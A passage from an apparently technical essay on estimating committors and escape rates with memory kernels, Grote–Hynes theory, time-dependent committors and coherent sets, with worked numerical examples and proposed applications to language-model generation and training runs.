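with D_0 = 1 and no terms from before the start. The first coefficient comes from counts of single steps. On its own, it would give D_2 = 0.36. The true value is 0.52, and the second coefficient supplies the missing 0.16. Each later coefficient is a tenth of the one before, so two corrections are enough to bring the time scale within 2% of the truth.

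The kernel shrinks at a constant rate because the basin label omits only whether the process is next to the door. *Relative Entropy Revivals* notes that a process with an exponential kernel is equivalent to a Markov process with a larger state. In such cases, the memory kernel and the hidden-state model describe the same process.

The advantage of a kernel is that it needs only short trajectories, which according to *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics* (2024) have to last only about as long as the kernel takes to decay. The same paper finds peculiarities in the standard way of extracting the kernel and mentions two newer alternatives. The kernel is also sensitive to noise. Each coefficient is the difference between a measured value and a prediction, so small errors in the counts can obscure the later coefficients. O'Connor and Huang, in the roundtable by Zuckerman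 and colleagues, nevertheless expect models of molecules to increasingly include memory explicitly, rather than treat it only as a source of error.

### Grote–Hynes theory

When the coordinate is continuous, the corresponding tool is the *generalised Langevin equation*. For a particle of unit mass, it reads

dv/dt = −U′(x) − ∫₀ᵗ ζ(t − s) v(s) ds + R(t).

Here v is the velocity, U the potential and R the random force. The kernel ζ makes the drag depend on past velocities, for example when the water around a molecule takes time to respond to its motion.

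Grote–Hynes theory, which dates from 1980, gives the escape rate for such a particle:

k = (λ/ω) k₀, where λ² + λ ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) ζ(t) dt = ω².

The rate k₀ is the escape rate if no particle turned back after reaching the barrier top, and ω² is the curvature of the barrier there. The solution λ is the rate at which a small displacement from the top grows. For example, with ω = 1 and a total drag strength of 5, the escape rate is 19% of k₀ if the drag acts at once. It is 23% if the drag's memory fades over 1 unit of time, and 75% if it fades over 10 units, because the particle crosses the barrier before most of the drag builds up.

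The theory assumes a known potential, equilibrium in the starting valley, and noise whose strength matches the drag. No one has established any of these for generated text. However, one can still correct for failed escapes. After a token breaks a repetition loop, the text may soon return to the same sentence. If 2% of cycles break the loop and 80% of those breaks lead straight back, the rate of lasting escapes is 0.4% per cycle. One can measure the fraction of breaks that lead back by sampling continuations, without a potential or a friction kernel.

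### A test on a peptide

Lorpaiboon and colleagues tested a memory correction on AIB₉, a chain of nine identical building blocks that can coil into a left-handed or a right-handed helix. They used 6,910 simulations of 20 nanoseconds each and grouped the molecule's configurations into 18 coarse states. For comparison, they ran 20 simulations of 15 microseconds each, which gave an inverse rate of 50 to 60 nanoseconds for switching from the left-handed to the right-handed helix.

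The estimate entered this range at a lag of about 0.05 nanoseconds with the memory correction, compared with about 0.5 nanoseconds without it. Any value in the range is within about 10% of its midpoint. At the shorter lag, the uncorrected method drastically underestimated the travel time from every part of the landscape.

The committors improved only a little, which is a serious limitation for anyone who mainly wants outcome probabilities, although they improved clearly in a simpler landscape with three wells. There, the correction could also make the estimated inverse rate rise above the true value before coming back down. The curve looked flat near its peak, so a plateau test could have falsely indicated convergence. When Lorpaiboon and colleagues added more memory terms without lengthening the total lag, the estimate settled on a wrong value.

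### Committors that change with time

All four repairs still assume fixed rules. When the rules change, one has to use the backward form of the averaging rule, with separate transition probabilities P_n for each step:

q_n(x) = Σ_y P_n(x,y) q_{n+1}(y).

Suppose a process is in a middle state between A and B. At each step it stays there with probability 0.5. If it leaves, it goes to B with probability 0.8 in steps 0 to 2 and 0.2 from step 3 on. The probabilities are constant from step 3, so the committor there is 0.2. At step 2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.65 at step 1 and 0.725 at step 0.

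| Step | Probability of still being in the middle | Committor | In the middle and on the way to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

Pooled over all steps, 72.5% of exits lead to B. A model with fixed rules would therefore assign the middle state a committor of 0.725 at every step. This is correct at step 0 but more than three times the true value from step 3 on.

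The last column is an example of what *finite-time transition path theory* calculates. This theory, which *Extending Transition Path Theory* develops, describes the runs that go from A to B within a given time window. It combines the committor with a backward committor q⁻_n(x), the probability that a process now at x came most recently from A and not from B. The probability of being at x at step n on the way from A to B is

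q⁻_n(x) · P(X_n = x) · q_n(x).

The table assumes that every run has just come from A, so q⁻ is 1 throughout.

The time window can change which route transitions take, as well as how many succeed. In a landscape with two deep wells and a shallower third one, most transitions take a detour through the third well if time is unlimited, because the barriers there are lower. In a short window, runs that take the detour get stuck in the third well and run out of time, so the successful ones go straight over the higher barrier. Similarly, the failures a developer collects under a short token budget may arise in different ways from those collected under a long one.

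This method needs a separate transition matrix for every step. With 10 states, each matrix has 90 free probabilities, so 1,000 steps would require 90,000. Pooling neighbouring steps reduces the number but introduces an error if the rules change within the pool. If the rules depend on a known quantity, such as the learning rate, we can instead estimate how the probabilities vary with that quantity. *Extending Transition Path Theory* also covers rules that switch at random between a few regimes, by adding the current regime to the state.

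### Basins that move

The recursion works even if the sets A and B change at every step. This suits generation, where no context recurs. The 500-token texts still in a repetition loop form one set, and the 501-token texts still in it form another. Together, such sets can serve as a basin, even though the process visits each of them only once.

*Coherent sets* are moving sets that keep most of their contents (the name has nothing to do with coherent text). Oceanographers use them to find eddies that carry the same water over long distances. Formally, one looks for a set S_0 at the start of a time window and a set S_N at the end such that

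P(X_N is in S_N, given that X_0 is in S_0)

is close to 1. To exclude trivial answers such as the whole space, one also asks the same of everything outside the two sets. The usual method calculates the transition matrix for the whole window and finds the sets from its leading singular vectors, which come in pairs, one for the start and one for the end.

A process on a ring of ten positions shows how a moving block can differ from a fixed basin. At each step, the process moves one place clockwise with probability 0.98, moves two places with probability 0.01, or stays put with probability 0.01. A fixed block of five neighbouring positions, evenly filled, loses 20% of its contents in one step. A block that moves one place clockwise at every step loses only 0.4%. A search for fixed basins would find none. The token clusters that travel around an ellipse in Mireles James's model of attention are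 a similar case.

Coherent sets depend on the chosen time window, and a set that holds together for 50 steps may break up over 100. They also don't have a constant escape rate, because both the dynamics and the sets change. One could still calculate a committor between two coherent sets.

### Repairs for generation

Estimating the probability of an outcome in generation requires none of these repairs, because one can sample continuations from the full text. Estimating a committor of 0.01 with a relative error of 10% takes about 9,900 continuations according to the error formula given by Pigeon and colleagues, or about 2 million tokens at 200 tokens per continuation.

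These repairs are useful when a monitor has to estimate the committor from a compressed hidden state while the model is writing. The natural first choice is to add history by giving the monitor a few earlier hidden states and the number of tokens left. One can then train it on the outcomes of sampled continuations and use a committor histogram to check whether anything important is still missing. Memory kernels are less suitable because the method of Lorpaiboon and colleagues assumes fixed rules and a process that keeps returning to the same states, whereas the rules of any compressed description change as a model learns from its context.

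*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* fits a switching model with hidden regimes, similar to that of Carson and Reisizadeh, to language models' activations at the end of each sentence. In four models trained for reasoning, the regime stayed the same from one sentence to the next between 77% and 82% of the time, averaged over datasets. In a Markov chain, this corresponds to stays of about four to six sentences. The reported eigenvalues imply slowest time scales of roughly 8 to 14 sentences, compared with 4 to 7 for the models before reasoning training. The persistence fell sharply when the sentences were shuffled. These stays are longer than those in Chang and colleagues' categories, but the main results include only the slowest time scale, so we cannot tell from them whether a gap separates it from the next.

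The same work uses the fitted model to discard partial texts that seem likely to fail. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this gave better accuracy than self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. The largest gain was 12.5 percentage points. Discarding texts this way resembles using a committor, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the model's scores are correct probabilities. Showing that would require sampling continuations from texts with equal scores.

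Zhou and colleagues' committors for diffusion language models are also time-dependent, because they depend on the number of steps left. It is unclear whether anyone has applied memory kernels or coherent sets to language models.

### Repairs for training

We can also restart training from its full state, but the 9,900 continuations in the last example would be 9,900 training runs, so we need to learn more from each run.

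Climate scientists face a similar problem because they have only one record of the past. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) estimates committors from a single observed trajectory. The method treats similar past states as interchangeable, so whatever followed one of them could also follow the others. In a six-variable model of the atmosphere, a record with only a few transitions gave a committor good enough to guide further simulations efficiently. This approach needs a trajectory that keeps returning to similar states. A training run rarely does, so one would have to combine many runs.

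Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks on several tasks with 40 random seeds each, summarised every checkpoint by 14 measures such as the size of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the combined runs. On modular addition, where networks grok, some runs went straight from the first hidden state to the low-error state, while others passed through one or two more states on the way. Some runs finished thousands of epochs earlier than others. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, all 40 runs took the same path.

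Forty runs give only a rough estimate of how often training takes a particular path. If 10 of them made a detour, the estimated probability of 25% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. The model also assumes that the chance of leaving each hidden state is fixed, which may not hold if the learning rate changes. The states may be stages of steady progress rather than basins, since the size of the weights grew at every transition on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues relate the time spent in each state to how long a finished run took to converge. They do not use it to forecast an outcome, so they have not estimated a committor.

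Short branches combined with the backward recursion look more promising for training. One would start branches from many checkpoints of a few runs, continue each for a small part of the schedule, and count transitions between coarse states separately for each stage. The recursion then combines these counts into a committor. A thousand branches that each cover 1% of a run take as much compute as ten full runs. The saving depends on the coarse states retaining enough information about the past. A memory correction could in principle relax that requirement, but it would have to handle rules that change during the run, which the correction of Lorpaiboon and colleagues does not.

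Anyone who builds such an estimate can test it with one outcome per run. Lucente and colleagues use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for B and 0 for A. If the true committor is q and the prediction is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

For a checkpoint with q = 0.5, a correct prediction scores 0.25 on average and a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.29. With 40 runs, the standard error of the second score is 0.03, so the test could barely distinguish the two.
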